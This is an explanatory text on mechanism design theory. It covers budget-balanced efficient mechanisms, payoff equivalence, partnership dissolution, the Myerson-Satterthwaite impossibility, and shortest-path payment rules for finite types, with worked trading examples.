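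The two citizens can have different thresholds. If one values the project at 70 or more and the other at 30 or more, they can always pay 70 and 30. In general, the lowest possible values must together cover the cost. The same condition applies in trade, where the buyer's lowest value must cover the seller's highest cost.

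## Does it help to require truthfulness and participation only in expectation?

A buyer and a seller with overlapping ranges of values can't trade efficiently without a subsidy if honesty must always be best and neither may ever lose. These demands are strict, since a trader might accept an occasional loss if she expects to gain on average, and she might report honestly because honesty is best for her on average.

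Suppose truthfulness and participation need to hold only in expectation, and everyone, including the designer, knows how likely each type is. Suppose too that types are independent, so a participant's own type reveals nothing about the others' (results for dependent types are very different). The budget can then be balanced exactly in every problem, as long as nobody can leave. If people can leave, exact balance depends on whether there is enough money on average.

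### Paying for the expected effect on others

A Groves mechanism pays participant i the total value that the others get from the chosen outcome. This amount depends on everybody's reports at once, which is why it is so hard to find someone who can finance it without gaining a reason to lie. The designer can instead pay i the *average* of this amount, given i's report:

Eᵢ(vᵢ) = the average of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) over the others' possible types.

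This average depends on no report except i's own, so the other n − 1 participants can share the bill equally. Participant i's payment is then

pᵢ(v) = (1/(n − 1)) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ Eⱼ(vⱼ) − Eᵢ(vᵢ).

Economists call these *expected-externality payments*. They belong to the balanced mechanism that Arrow, and also d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, published in 1979.

The payments always sum to zero, because j receives Eⱼ and each of the n − 1 others pays 1/(n − 1) of it. They also make honesty optimal in expectation when the others are honest. In that case, i's expected utility is the average total value of the outcome, calculated from everyone's true types, minus what i expects to pay toward the others' Eⱼ. That amount doesn't depend on i's report. An honest report leads to the outcome with the largest total value whatever the others' types are, so it also gives the largest average.

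In the trading example, suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be 1 or 3 and the seller's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 2. A buyer who reports 3 always gets the good, which costs the seller 1 on average, so her E is −1. If she reports 1, her E is 0. The seller's E is 2 if he reports a cost of 0 and 1.5 if he reports a cost of 2. The payments are as follows:

| Profile | Trade | Buyer pays seller | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
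|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | yes | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| (3,0) | yes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (3,2) | yes | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1,2) | no | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

A buyer with a value of 3 expects to gain 0.25 if she is honest and to lose 0.25 if she claims a value of 1. As in Myerson's mechanism, this incentive to be honest depends on her not knowing the seller's cost. If she finds out that the cost is 0, she gets nothing by being honest and 1 by lying.

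A buyer with a value of 1 expects to lose 1.25, so she would rather stay out. The formula does not account for what people could get by staying out. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) point out this weakness in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* and make it the starting point of their paper.

A fixed transfer from the seller to the buyer would not affect anybody's incentive to be honest. The buyer needs 1.25, but a seller with a cost of 2 expects to gain only 1, so he would leave if he had to give up more than that. The traders are 0.25 short. (Since each trader has only two types, some other payments are also truthful in expectation, and a few of them do satisfy every requirement.)

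The weakest-type mechanism has a deficit of 1 at (3,0) and none elsewhere. Since (3,0) occurs a quarter of the time, the mechanism's average deficit is also 0.25. The two numbers are equal because both mechanisms give each trader the same expected utility, apart from a fixed amount.

### Payoff equivalence

Krishna and Perry prove that when two mechanisms make the same decisions and are truthful in expectation, each participant's expected utilities under the two mechanisms differ by an amount that does not depend on that participant's type. This result, called *payoff equivalence*, assumes that each type space is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its types.

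To prove it, let Q(s) be the list of probabilities with which each outcome occurs if participant i reports type s and the others are honest. Write Q(s)·t for the average value of these outcomes to a participant whose true type is t, and U(t) for the expected utility of an honest participant of type t. If type t claims to be s, she faces the same outcomes and payments as an honest participant of type s, and only her value for the outcomes differs. Since honesty is best,

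U(t) ≥ U(s) + Q(s)·(t − s).

As i's type moves along the straight line from one type to another, the inequality gives, at each point, a straight line that touches the graph of U there and never rises above it. U is therefore convex along this path, so it has a slope almost everywhere, and its total change is the integral of that slope. Wherever U has a slope, it equals the slope of the touching line, which depends only on Q. Q depends on the decision rule and the probabilities but not on the payments, so the payments can't change the difference in expected utility between two types.

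The argument works only if the type space is convex, because the straight line between two types must stay inside it. For example, if a bidder's value is known to be either below 1 or above 2, an auctioneer may be able to charge the high group an extra entry fee without giving anyone a reason to lie.

An honest participant in a Groves mechanism expects the average welfare given her type, minus the average of her free term. By payoff equivalence, every efficient mechanism that is truthful in expectation therefore gives her

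Uᵢ(vᵢ) = E[W(v) | vᵢ] − kᵢ,

where E[W(v) | vᵢ] is average welfare given i's type and kᵢ is a constant. Weaker truthfulness allows many more payment rules than the Groves family contains. But to somebody who knows only her own type, each of them is worth exactly as much as a Groves mechanism with a fixed charge of kᵢ.

### From an average surplus to exact balance

Let oᵢ(vᵢ) again be what i gets by staying out. Every type of i is willing to take part if kᵢ is at most

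Mᵢ = the lowest value of E[W(v) | vᵢ] − oᵢ(vᵢ) over all of i's types.

The type that gives this lowest value, wᵢ, is i's weakest type *on average*. The corresponding weakest-type mechanism is the Groves mechanism with free term W(wᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − oᵢ(wᵢ), which averages Mᵢ. By the budget identity, its expected surplus is

S = M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ − (n − 1)E[W(v)].

Krishna and Perry's theorem states that, for independent types and convex type spaces, a mechanism can be efficient, truthful in expectation, individually rational on average and exactly balanced if and only if S is not negative.

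Suppose first that such a mechanism exists. Its participants' expected utilities add up to nE[W(v)] minus the sum of the constants kᵢ. Since the payments sum to zero, the expected utilities also add up to E[W(v)], so the constants add up to (n − 1)E[W(v)]. Each kᵢ is at most Mᵢ, so the Mᵢ add up to at least (n − 1)E[W(v)], which means S is not negative.

For the other direction, start from the expected-externality payments. Their constants, cᵢ, also add up to (n − 1)E[W(v)], but some may be larger than Mᵢ. Now add a fixed charge of

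dᵢ = Mᵢ − cᵢ − S/n

to each participant's payment. A negative charge is a grant. These charges sum to zero, so the budget still balances at every profile, and they don't depend on any report, so honesty is still best on average. Participant i's new constant is Mᵢ − S/n, which is no more than Mᵢ if S is not negative. Every type is therefore willing to take part. (Krishna and Perry give the whole surplus to one participant instead of dividing it equally, which works just as well.)

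This solves the heirs' problem if an heir who stays out gives up any claim to the object. The pivot rule then has no deficit, so S can't be negative. The heirs can always give the object to the one who values it most and keep all the money among themselves, which no Groves mechanism allows. A company can do the same when it divides scarce resources among its divisions. But honesty is now best only in expectation, not for every possible set of reports by the others, and some heirs will sometimes end up with a loss.

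Requiring truthfulness and participation only in expectation doesn't make it possible to decide efficiently on the project that costs 100 without a deficit. Suppose two citizens' values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Whenever the project goes ahead, the weakest-type mechanism leaves a deficit equal to welfare, so the expected deficit is about 16.7. Balancing the budget only on average doesn't help either, because there is never a surplus to offset these deficits. Krishna and Perry show that such a shortfall arises whenever citizens may value the project at nothing and there is some chance that it is worth more than it costs.

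Relaxing the participation requirement helps only if participant i's weakest type depends on the others' types. If nobody may ever lose, the free term must be small enough for whichever type of i is weakest against each combination of the others' types. If participants only have to avoid losing on average, it must be small enough for just one type, so it can be larger. A citizen who values a public project at 0 is the weakest type whatever the others' values are, so relaxing the requirement doesn't help. In a partnership, relaxing it can determine whether the mechanism can both meet the participation requirement and balance the budget.

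### Two partners who want to separate

Two partners own a business, and one of them should buy the other out. Partner 1 owns a share r₁, and partner 2 owns the rest, r₂. Partner i values the whole business at vᵢ, a number between 0 and 1. The two values are independent, and all numbers in that range are equally likely. Efficiency requires that the partner with the higher value gets the whole business. A partner who refuses to take part keeps a share worth rᵢvᵢ.

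Suppose partner 1's value is x. With probability x, partner 2's value is lower and welfare is x. Otherwise welfare is partner 2's value, which then averages (1 + x)/2. Average welfare given x is therefore

x × x + (1 − x) × (1 + x)/2 = (1 + x²)/2.

Subtracting r₁x gives an expression that is lowest at x = r₁, so M₁ = (1 − r₁²)/2. In the same way, M₂ = (1 − r₂²)/2. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the test is

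(1 − r₁²)/2 + (1 − r₂²)/2 ≥ 2/3, or equivalently r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3.

The partners can separate efficiently if the smaller share is at least about 0.211. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) derives the general version of this test for any number of partners whose values come from the same distribution.

The weakest partner is the one whose chance of winning the business equals her share of it. If she owns half and values the business at 0.5, she wins half the time, so on average she neither buys nor sells. She has no reason to overstate or understate her value, so the designer doesn't have to pay her to be honest. A sole owner can only sell, so he always has a reason to exaggerate what the business is worth to him, and his weakest type is the one with the highest value.

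Under the expected-externality payments, the partner with the higher value buys out the other for half the difference between the squares of their values. With equal shares and values of 0.8 and 0.4, the price is (0.64 − 0.16)/2 = 0.24, for a half that is worth 0.2 to the seller and 0.4 to the buyer. But if the values are 0.9 and 0.8, the seller receives 0.085 for a half that is worth 0.4 to her. She still expects to gain from taking part before she knows her partner's value, because her expected payoff is about 0.49, compared with 0.4 from staying out.

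If no partner may ever lose, equal shares aren't enough to balance the budget. Partner 1 gains least when her value equals partner 2's, so her free term can be at most v₂/2. The limits on the two partners' free terms add up to the average of their values, but welfare is the higher value. Every mechanism that satisfies the strict requirements therefore has a deficit of at least |v₁ − v₂|/2, which averages 1/6. When partners only need to avoid losing on average, this deficit becomes an expected surplus of 1/12.

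If the partners own unequal shares, the one with the smaller share must first pay the other a fixed amount equal to a quarter of the difference in shares. For shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the payment is 0.1. It compensates the larger owner, whom the price formula otherwise treats as if she owned only half.

Cramton and colleagues also describe a bidding game with the same result. After any fixed payments, the partners submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the business. Each partner pays their own bid minus the average of the others' bids. With two partners and evenly distributed values, each partner in equilibrium bids half the square of their value, which gives the prices above. With more than two partners, losing bidders may also have to pay.

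When the partners' values all come from the same continuous distribution, equal shares always pass the test and sole ownership always fails. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, 58 percent of possible ownership divisions pass with two partners, 93 percent with four and 99 percent with six. The largest share one partner can hold in a division that passes rises more slowly, from 79 percent with two partners to 82 percent with 20 and 88 percent with 200.

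These results are also relevant to how governments hand out licences. When Cramton and colleagues wrote, the US Federal Communications Commission had proposed to allocate cellular telephone franchises by lottery. The winner would become the sole owner, so resale could not reliably move the franchise to the applicant who valued it most. Before the draw, however, each of n applicants effectively owned a 1/n share. Cramton and colleagues suggest that the applicants form a group that is certain to win, then use the bidding game to decide who gets the franchise.

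The fixed payments depend on the distribution of values, which the designer may know less well than the partners do. A simpler auction avoids this problem. The winner pays a price between the highest and second-highest bids, and the partners divide the money equally. This always works for equal shares, but because the money is divided equally whatever the shares are, it fails if they are too unequal. With evenly distributed values, no share may exceed 57.7 percent if there are two partners, or 5.54 percent if there are 20.

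### When one person owns everything

If partner 1 owns the whole business, M₁ is 0 and M₂ is 1/2, so their sum is 1/6 short of the required 2/3. The partners are then a seller and a buyer, and the shortfall is an instance of Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem. The average deficit is the same as when neither trader may ever end up worse off, because the seller with the highest cost and the buyer with the lowest value are the weakest types whatever the other trader's type.

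A short calculation gives the subsidy for other distributions. The prices that the weakest-type mechanism sets for a buyer and a seller leave a deficit equal to the length of the part of the overlap between the two ranges that lies between the actual cost and the actual value. A point t in the overlap lies between them if the cost is below t and the value is above t. If F(t) is the probability that the cost is below t, and G(t) the probability that the value is below t, this happens with probability F(t) × (1 − G(t)). Adding up over all points in the overlap gives

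expected subsidy = ∫ F(t) × (1 − G(t)) dt.

Myerson and Satterthwaite derive the same formula in a different way. If every part of each range has positive probability, both factors are positive inside the overlap, so the subsidy is positive too. By payoff equivalence, no efficient mechanism that is truthful in expectation and individually rational on average can work with a smaller subsidy. By the revelation principle, this also applies to haggling, sealed offers and several rounds of bargaining. The theorem assumes that each trader's value can fall anywhere in its range, and a fixed price can work if each trader has only a few separate possible values.

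How much does it help if the buyer tends to value the good more than the seller does? Suppose the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer's value anywhere from a to 1 + a. The overlap then runs from a to 1. The expected subsidy is

(1 − a)³/6 + a(1 − a)² + a²(1 − a).

The first term comes from cases where both the cost and the value lie in the overlap, and the second from cases where only one does. The third term comes from cases where the cost is below the overlap and the value is above it, so the deficit equals the full length of the overlap.

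| a | Average gain from trade | Expected subsidy | Subsidy as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.320 | 0.258 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 0.753 | 0.190 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The subsidy at first rises with a, because more trades take place and most of them need a subsidy. It peaks at about 0.276 when a is about 0.41. But as a share of the gain from trade, the subsidy falls throughout as a increases. At a = 1, a fixed price of 1 is acceptable to every buyer and every seller.

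Having more partners can also make efficient trade possible. Suppose two people each own half of the business, two others own nothing, and all four values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Cramton and colleagues' test for four partners requires the sum of the shares, each raised to the power 4/3, to be at most 0.8. Here the sum is about 0.794, so efficient trade is just possible. They prove that any ownership structure passes the test if each owner is replaced by enough smaller owners who split that share equally.

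Ownership can matter in less obvious ways when there are two assets. Suppose a product requires two patents, each worthless without the other, and two firms value the pair at independent amounts, evenly distributed between 0 and 1. If each firm owns one patent, staying out is worth nothing, so M₁ and M₂ are both 1/2. Their sum is 1, above the required 2/3. If one firm owns both patents, the test fails, as it does for a sole owner of a business.

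In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) find a general pattern of this kind for two people and two different assets. If the assets are worth more together than separately, efficient trade can be possible when each person owns one, but not when one person owns both. If the assets are worth less together, the reverse holds, because a person who owns both may be happy to give one up. Figueroa and Skreta allow a second asset to be a burden, like a patent with high maintenance fees, an assumption they note is important for some of their results.

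### Committing before one knows one's type

The tests so far assume that people decide whether to take part after learning their own types. If they have to commit before then, participation is much easier to secure, because the charge kᵢ only has to leave i no worse off on average over all of i's types. The designer can always find such charges, with a balanced budget, if the efficient outcome is worth at least as much on average as all the outside options together. This condition holds whenever the designer can choose the status quo as an outcome.

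Repeated trade lies between these two cases. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, considers a seller with one perishable good to sell in each of two periods. Costs and values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, so the weakest-type mechanism has an average deficit of 1/6 per period, or 1/3 in total.

If the traders draw new values in the second period, each expects to gain 1/6 from it, whatever their type in the first. The designer can charge each an entry fee of 1/6 at the start, and the two fees exactly cover the expected deficit. But if values stay the same, a seller with a cost of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0 know that they will gain nothing in either period, so they won't pay any fee and the whole deficit remains.

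Yoon also looks at intermediate cases in which each trader's value starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and stays the same in the second period with probability α. Fees can cover the deficit only if α is at most 1/2, so with two periods the scheme fails whenever values are more likely to persist than to change. This limits its use in ongoing business relationships, where a firm with high costs this month will probably have high costs next month too.

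### Groves payments that balance on average

Expected-externality payments balance the budget at every profile, but they don't guarantee that honesty is each participant's best choice whatever the others report. A designer who can tolerate occasional deficits can keep that guarantee and require budget balance and participation only on average. *Achieving PAC Guarantees in Mechanism Design through Multi-Armed Bandits* (Osogami, Kinoshita and Wasserkrug, 2026) takes this approach.

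They allow the designer to set two targets. Each type vᵢ must expect a utility of at least θ(vᵢ), which may be its outside option, and the organiser must expect revenue of exactly ρ, which is zero for a balanced budget. A suitable Groves mechanism exists if

Σᵢ (the lowest value of E[W(v) | vᵢ] − θ(vᵢ)) ≥ (n − 1)E[W(v)] + ρ.

When θ equals the outside option and ρ = 0, this condition becomes S ≥ 0. The condition is sufficient whether or not types are independent. For independent types, it is also necessary within the Groves family, even with finitely many types. When types are dependent, a Groves mechanism may meet both targets even if the condition fails.

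If the condition holds, every free term can be a constant, which is a fixed entry fee. Each participant's fee is the lowest value in the formula for that participant, minus a share of any surplus. Because the fee is no higher than this lowest value, every type is willing to take part, and by the budget identity, the fees bring in enough money on average.

In the trading example, the lowest average welfare is 0.5 for each trader, and average welfare overall is 1.25. The condition fails for a balanced budget because 0.5 + 0.5 is less than 1.25, but it holds if the organiser accepts an expected loss of 0.25. Each trader then pays a fee of 0.5. When they trade, the buyer also pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. At (3,0) the organiser loses 2, and at (1,2) the organiser gains 1 while each trader loses 0.5. The weakest-type mechanism has the same average deficit, but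 the organiser never loses more than 1 and no trader is ever worse off. A fixed fee is simpler to compute, but its results vary more from case to case.

Fixed fees leave the designer far fewer numbers to choose. With n participants and K types each, a designer who lets the free terms vary with the others' reports must choose nK^(n−1) numbers. For eight participants with eight types each, that is almost 17 million, compared with eight fixed fees. Osogami, Wasserkrug and Shamash earlier searched for all nK^(n−1) numbers by computer, but applied their method only to networks of two traders.

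The lowest average welfare is still hard to calculate exactly, because that requires finding the efficient outcome at each of the Kⁿ possible profiles. Osogami and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They treat a participant's types as the options in a multi-armed bandit, a standard statistical problem in which each option has an unknown average payout. To sample a type, the computer draws types for the other participants at random and calculates welfare. After each round, it drops any type whose average is clearly too high to be the lowest. It stops when the margin of error for the remaining types is small enough.

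The designer needs only the size of the lowest average, not which type it belongs to, whereas the usual aim in such problems is to find the best machine. Osogami and colleagues prove that estimating the lowest average to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes a number of samples proportional to (K/ε²) × log(1/δ), and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For all n participants together, the number is proportional to (nK/ε²) × log(n/δ), so it grows only slightly faster than the number of participants. But ε is measured on a scale where welfare runs from 0 to 1. If the possible range of welfare grows with the number of participants, the number of samples needed to keep the error below a fixed sum of money grows faster than that.

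Sampling errors can't affect efficiency or truthfulness, because any fixed fee preserves both. They can only make a fee too high for some type to participate or leave the organiser short of money. To guard against this, the designer lowers each fee by the possible error in its estimate and adds a similar margin to the revenue target. Participation and budget balance then both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. This works only if the estimated surplus is large enough to cover the margins, so the method is inconclusive when the true surplus is close to zero.

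Osogami and colleagues tested the method on simulated markets for a single kind of item, in which each participant might turn out to be a buyer or a seller. In the largest market, with 128 participants and eight types each, an exact calculation would require computing about 10¹¹⁵ efficient outcomes. The number of samples the method needed, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to the number of participants. The advantage was smaller when they increased the number of types instead, because each additional type also has to be tested.

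In markets with eight participants and eight types, the estimates gave participants nearly the same expected utilities as the exact results. The organiser's expected revenue was less accurate, because the errors in all eight fees add up. Raising the revenue target by 0.1 raised expected revenue by the same amount and cost each participant 0.0125.

Even with exact calculations, the organiser of these markets expected a loss if the fees were low enough for every type to take part. Raising the fees enough to balance the budget on average meant that some types expected to lose by taking part.

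## What more is possible when types are finite or come in separate groups?

The fixed fees that Osogami and colleagues tested and the weakest-type payments both belong to the Groves family. On connected type spaces, a designer has no truthful payments outside this family. Gaps between types make others possible, and some of them bring in more money. For example, when the seller's cost is 2, a Groves mechanism that never leaves the buyer worse off can charge her at most 2. But if her value can only be 1 or 3, she would still report it truthfully if the price were 3. The extra 1 could help cover a deficit elsewhere.

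### A separate term for each outcome

Outside the Groves family, the term h(b) in participant i's payment may vary with the chosen outcome b. Under the honesty condition given earlier, h(b) can exceed h(a) by at most the smallest margin by which b beats a among i's types that lead to b. Prasad and colleagues add a second limit to keep i from leaving. If staying out is worth zero, h(b) can be at most the lowest welfare among those types.

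A Groves free term has to leave even the weakest of all i's types no worse off for taking part. Here the term can vary with the outcome, so each one has to do this only for the weakest of the types that lead to that outcome. The terms can't differ so much that i would rather lie.

Prasad and colleagues illustrate the difference with an auction of two items, A and B. The first bidder offers 5 for A, the second offers 3 for B and the third offers 1 for A. Nobody wants anything else. The auctioneer knew beforehand that the first bidder wanted just one of the items and valued it at 4 or more, but didn't know which item it was. Giving A to the first bidder and B to the second is efficient.

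Without the first bidder, the other two would get 3 + 1 = 4. With her they get 3, so under the pivot rule she pays 1. The weakest-type mechanism instead uses the total welfare if she were the weakest bidder she could have been. If she wanted A and valued it at 4, welfare would be 4 + 3 = 7. If she wanted B and valued it at 4, she would displace the second bidder, and welfare would be 4 + 1 = 5. The free term is the lower of the two, 5. With separate terms, the auctioneer can use 7 when she wins A and 5 when she wins B.

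| Payment rule | Term when she wins A | Others' value | She pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot rule | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Weakest type | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Separate terms | 7 | 3 | 4 |

If she had wanted B instead, she would also have paid 5 − 1 = 4 under the separate terms. In effect, the auctioneer charges 4 for whichever item she wants. She is always willing to pay that, and she has no reason to ask for the other item, which is worthless to her. The auctioneer can't charge more without driving away a bidder whose value is exactly 4.

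The weakest-type mechanism charges 2 less for A because a bidder who takes A leaves B to somebody who values it more than the third bidder values A. If the bidder's possible types formed a connected set, the auctioneer would need this discount to keep her honest. Since no type lies between the two groups, the discount is unnecessary.

### Why one payment rule collects the most

Prasad and colleagues prove that raising the term for one outcome never forces the designer to lower it for another, so the designer doesn't have to choose between several good rules. They do this by turning the limits into distances.

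The two limits on h can be shown as a graph with a point for each outcome that participant i could bring about, plus a starting point. An arrow runs from the start to each outcome b, with length equal to the lowest welfare among the types that lead to b. Another arrow runs from each outcome a to each outcome b, with length equal to the smallest margin by which b beats a among the types that lead to b. Under the two limits, h(b) is at most the length of the arrow from the start to b, and at most h(a) plus the length of the arrow from a to b.

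Adding up the limits along any route from the start to b shows that h(b) can't exceed the length of that route, so it can't exceed the length of the shortest one. If the designer sets every term equal to the length of its shortest route, all the limits hold, because a route to b through a can't be shorter than the shortest route to b. So every term reaches its highest possible value at the same time.

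The designer draws a separate graph for each participant and each list of the others' types, so collecting the most possible from one participant at one profile doesn't reduce what can be collected from other participants or at other profiles. For a given way of breaking ties, one payment rule collects at least as much from every participant at every profile as any other efficient, truthful and individually rational rule. The designer can find this rule without knowing any probabilities.

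The arrows between outcomes never have negative length, because no outcome has a higher total value than the efficient one. The shortest route to any outcome is therefore at least as long as the shortest arrow from the start, whose length is the weakest-type free term. So the best rule never charges less than the weakest-type mechanism, and it charges the same when i's own type leads to the same outcome as the weakest type.

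In the auction above, all the shortest routes are direct. A detour can be shorter if the first bidder may value both items, although she can still win only one. Suppose one of her possible types values A at 4 and B at 5. She should get A, because the second bidder can then have B and welfare is 7 instead of 6. But if each item cost 4, she would gain nothing from A and 1 from B, so she would lie to get B. The direct arrow to A has length 7, while the route through B has length 5 + 1 = 6, so the term for A falls to 6 and its price to 3. Prasad and colleagues point out that this type makes the auctioneer's knowledge less precise, so the auctioneer earns less.

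The number of outcomes can be enormous, since there are 10²⁰ ways to distribute just 20 items among 10 bidders. Prasad and colleagues therefore offer a second version, with one term for each connected piece of the type space. The uniqueness theorem implies that the term is constant within a piece, so a type space with K pieces needs a graph with only K + 1 points. The arrow from piece D to piece C measures how tempting it is for types in C to claim a type in D. If types in both pieces lead to the same outcome, the arrows between them have length zero in both directions, and the two pieces must share a term. A gap between types therefore helps only if it also separates decisions. Computing the arrow lengths may still be hard, and Prasad and colleagues leave that problem open.

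### An algorithm for finite types

For finite type spaces, Kinoshita and colleagues had published a similar construction a year earlier. In their graph, the points are participant i's types and the distances are payments rather than free terms.

Given the others' reports, the algorithm first finds the efficient outcome a(t) for each type t that i could have. It then draws an arrow from a starting point to each type t, with length t(a(t)), the most that type t would pay for that outcome. It also draws an arrow from each type s to each other type t, with length t(a(t)) − t(a(s)), the most that t can pay beyond what s pays before t would rather claim to be s. Each type pays the length of the shortest path to it from the starting point.

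When the seller's cost is 2, the arrow from the start to a buyer's value of 1, which leads to no trade, has length 0, and the arrow from the start to a value of 3 has length 3. The arrow from 1 to 3 has length 3, and the arrow back has length −1. The shortest distance from the start is therefore 0 for a value of 1 and 3 for a value of 3, so the buyer pays 3 for the good.

If a round trip had a negative total length, repeating it would shorten a route without end, and no payments could satisfy the limits. Efficiency rules this out because the others' values cancel out over a round trip, as in Heydenreich and colleagues' test for unique payments, leaving a sum of margins that are never negative.

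If participant i has K types, the algorithm must compute K efficient outcomes and about K² arrow lengths. Bellman–Ford, a standard shortest-path method, then takes a number of steps proportional to at most K³. Merging types that lead to the same outcome can reduce this number. Because the algorithm only considers changes to one report at a time, 16 participants with 16 types each require at most 256 efficient outcomes, even though there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible profiles. But when a decision has very many possible outcomes, finding even one efficient outcome may take too long.

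Kinoshita and colleagues compared their payments with the weakest-type mechanism on random problems with up to 32 participants, 256 outcomes and 16 types per participant. They drew each type's value for each outcome independently from the whole numbers between −100 and 100, then picked one type per participant at random. The new payments needed a smaller subsidy or left a larger surplus in 91.1 percent of cases with 8 participants, 88.3 percent with 16 and 84.9 percent with 32. The average saving tended to grow with the number of participants and outcomes, and was largest for an intermediate number of types. With only one type per participant, the new payments save nothing because both mechanisms charge everyone their full value.

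These percentages depend on how the problems were built. When values could only be −1, 0 or 1, so that ties were common, the share for 16 participants fell to 71.6 percent. Independent random values also scatter a participant's types widely, leaving large gaps between them. In a market where types differ only in how much they value one good, neighbouring types are much more alike. Even when the subsidy is smaller, the mechanism may still need one.

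The way a rule breaks ties can also affect the payments a mechanism must make. In an example by Kinoshita and colleagues, participant A has one of two types, and everyone knows participant B's type. If A has the first type, the efficient outcome is worth 1 to A and nothing to B. If A has the second type, either A or B must bear a loss of 2, and total welfare is the same either way. If the rule puts the loss on A and compensates A with 2, A could lie when A has the first type and collect the 2 without suffering any loss. To prevent this, the mechanism must pay A 1 for reporting the first type. If the rule puts the loss on B instead, A receives nothing for reporting the second type, and the mechanism can charge A 1 for reporting the first. A deficit under one tie-breaking rule may therefore be avoidable under another.

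### Completing the trading example

The best payments are now easy to find for the buyer with a value of 1 or 3 and the seller with a cost of 0 or 2.

| Profile | Weakest type: buyer pays, seller receives | Surplus | Best rule: buyer pays, seller receives | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (3,0) | 1, 2 | −1 | 1, 2 | −1 |
| (3,2) | 2, 2 | 0 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| (1,2) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
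| Average if equally likely | | −1/4 | | +1/4 |

The gaps don't help at (3,0), where, as shown earlier, every efficient, truthful and individually rational mechanism needs a subsidy of at least 1. But at (1,0) and (3,2) the organiser can now keep the whole gain from trade, which on average more than covers the deficit at (3,0).

This trade needs no average subsidy, although a designer who searched only among Groves mechanisms, as Osogami and colleagues do, would conclude that it needs one of 1/4. If honesty only has to be best on average, the traders also don't need an organiser who can carry losses from one trade to the next. They can trade at a price of 1 at (1,0), 1.5 at (3,0) and 2 at (3,2). The buyer pays the seller directly, so the budget balances exactly, and neither trader ever loses. A buyer with a value of 3 earns 1.5 or 1 if she is honest, which averages 1.25. If she claimed a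 value of 1, she would earn 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 1. A seller with a cost of 0 would likewise average 1.25 by being honest and 1 by claiming a cost of 2. The other two types could only lose by lying.

These prices differ only slightly from the split-the-difference prices of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which failed. The new prices give the buyer less reason to understate her value and the seller less reason to overstate his cost. But as with the expected-externality payments, honesty is no longer best for the buyer if she learns that the seller's cost is 0.

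The result also depends on the probabilities. Let p be the probability that the buyer's value is 3 and q the probability that the seller's cost is 0. With prices of 1 at (1,0) and 2 at (3,2), the price at (3,0) must be at most 1/q to keep the buyer honest and at least 3 − 1/p to keep the seller honest. Such a price exists if and only if

1/p + 1/q ≥ 3.

When this condition fails, no other payments work either, because even the best rule has a negative average surplus, p + q − 3pq. For example, if p and q are both 0.8, the profile (3,0) is so common that the average deficit is 0.32.

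In *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, Othman and Sandholm (2009) use the same values and costs. They drew 30,000 random pairs of probabilities and had a computer check, for each pair, whether any efficient mechanism could be truthful in expectation, attract every type and avoid a deficit. They report that such a mechanism existed for about 85 percent of the pairs. By the condition above, the exact share is 82 percent.

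### Does a fine grid of types bring the impossibility back?

With two types on each side, efficient trade is rarely a problem. Lamba (2022), in *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade*, credits Matsuo's *On incentive compatible, individually rational, and ex post efficient mechanisms* (1989) with noticing that a fixed price is efficient unless the four numbers rise in this order: low cost, low value, high cost, high value. The running example has this order. Lamba's calculation for equally likely types shows that efficient trade is still possible on average if the gap between the low value and the high cost is at most half the gap between the low cost and the high value. In the example, the seller's high cost could rise from 2 to 2.5 before a subsidy became necessary.

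For more types, Lamba gives truthful payments that take the gaps into account. When trade is efficient,

- the buyer pays the lowest of her possible values that is above the seller's actual cost;
- the seller receives the highest of his possible costs that is below the buyer's actual value.

Adding types can make it harder, but never easier, to guarantee that no participant loses and the organiser never runs a deficit. If the grid contains two costs and two values in Matsuo's order, the payments leave a deficit at some profile, however many other types there are.

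The organiser can break even on average if the possible values and costs are far enough apart. Suppose they alternate at equal distances, and let δ be the distance between two neighbouring values of the same trader. The buyer then pays δ/2 more than the seller's cost, and the seller receives δ/2 less than the buyer's value, so each trade has a deficit equal to its gain minus δ. On average, the organiser at least breaks even if the average gain per completed trade is at most δ. In the running example, δ is 2 and the three worthwhile trades gain 1, 3 and 1, or 5/3 on average, so the organiser has money left over on average. As the grid becomes finer, δ shrinks towards zero but the average gain does not, so the deficit approaches the full gain from trade, as it does for continuous types.

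Othman and Sandholm studied grids of this kind between 0 and 1. For evenly distributed values and costs, they found efficient trade possible with up to four types per trader and impossible with five or more. The average subsidy required is 0.017 with five types, 0.079 with ten and 0.119 with twenty. The formula gives 0.157 with a hundred types, close to the 1/6 required with continuous types.

They also drew 5,000 random pairs of distributions under each of several other schemes. In the first column below, the probabilities of the types are arbitrary. In the other columns, they come from bell-shaped distributions whose centres are independent, identical or on opposite sides of the middle.

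| Types per trader | Arbitrary | Independent centres | Identical centres | Opposite centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.4% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 25.5% | 70.2% | 100% | 56.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 31.7% | 14.1% | 33.7% |

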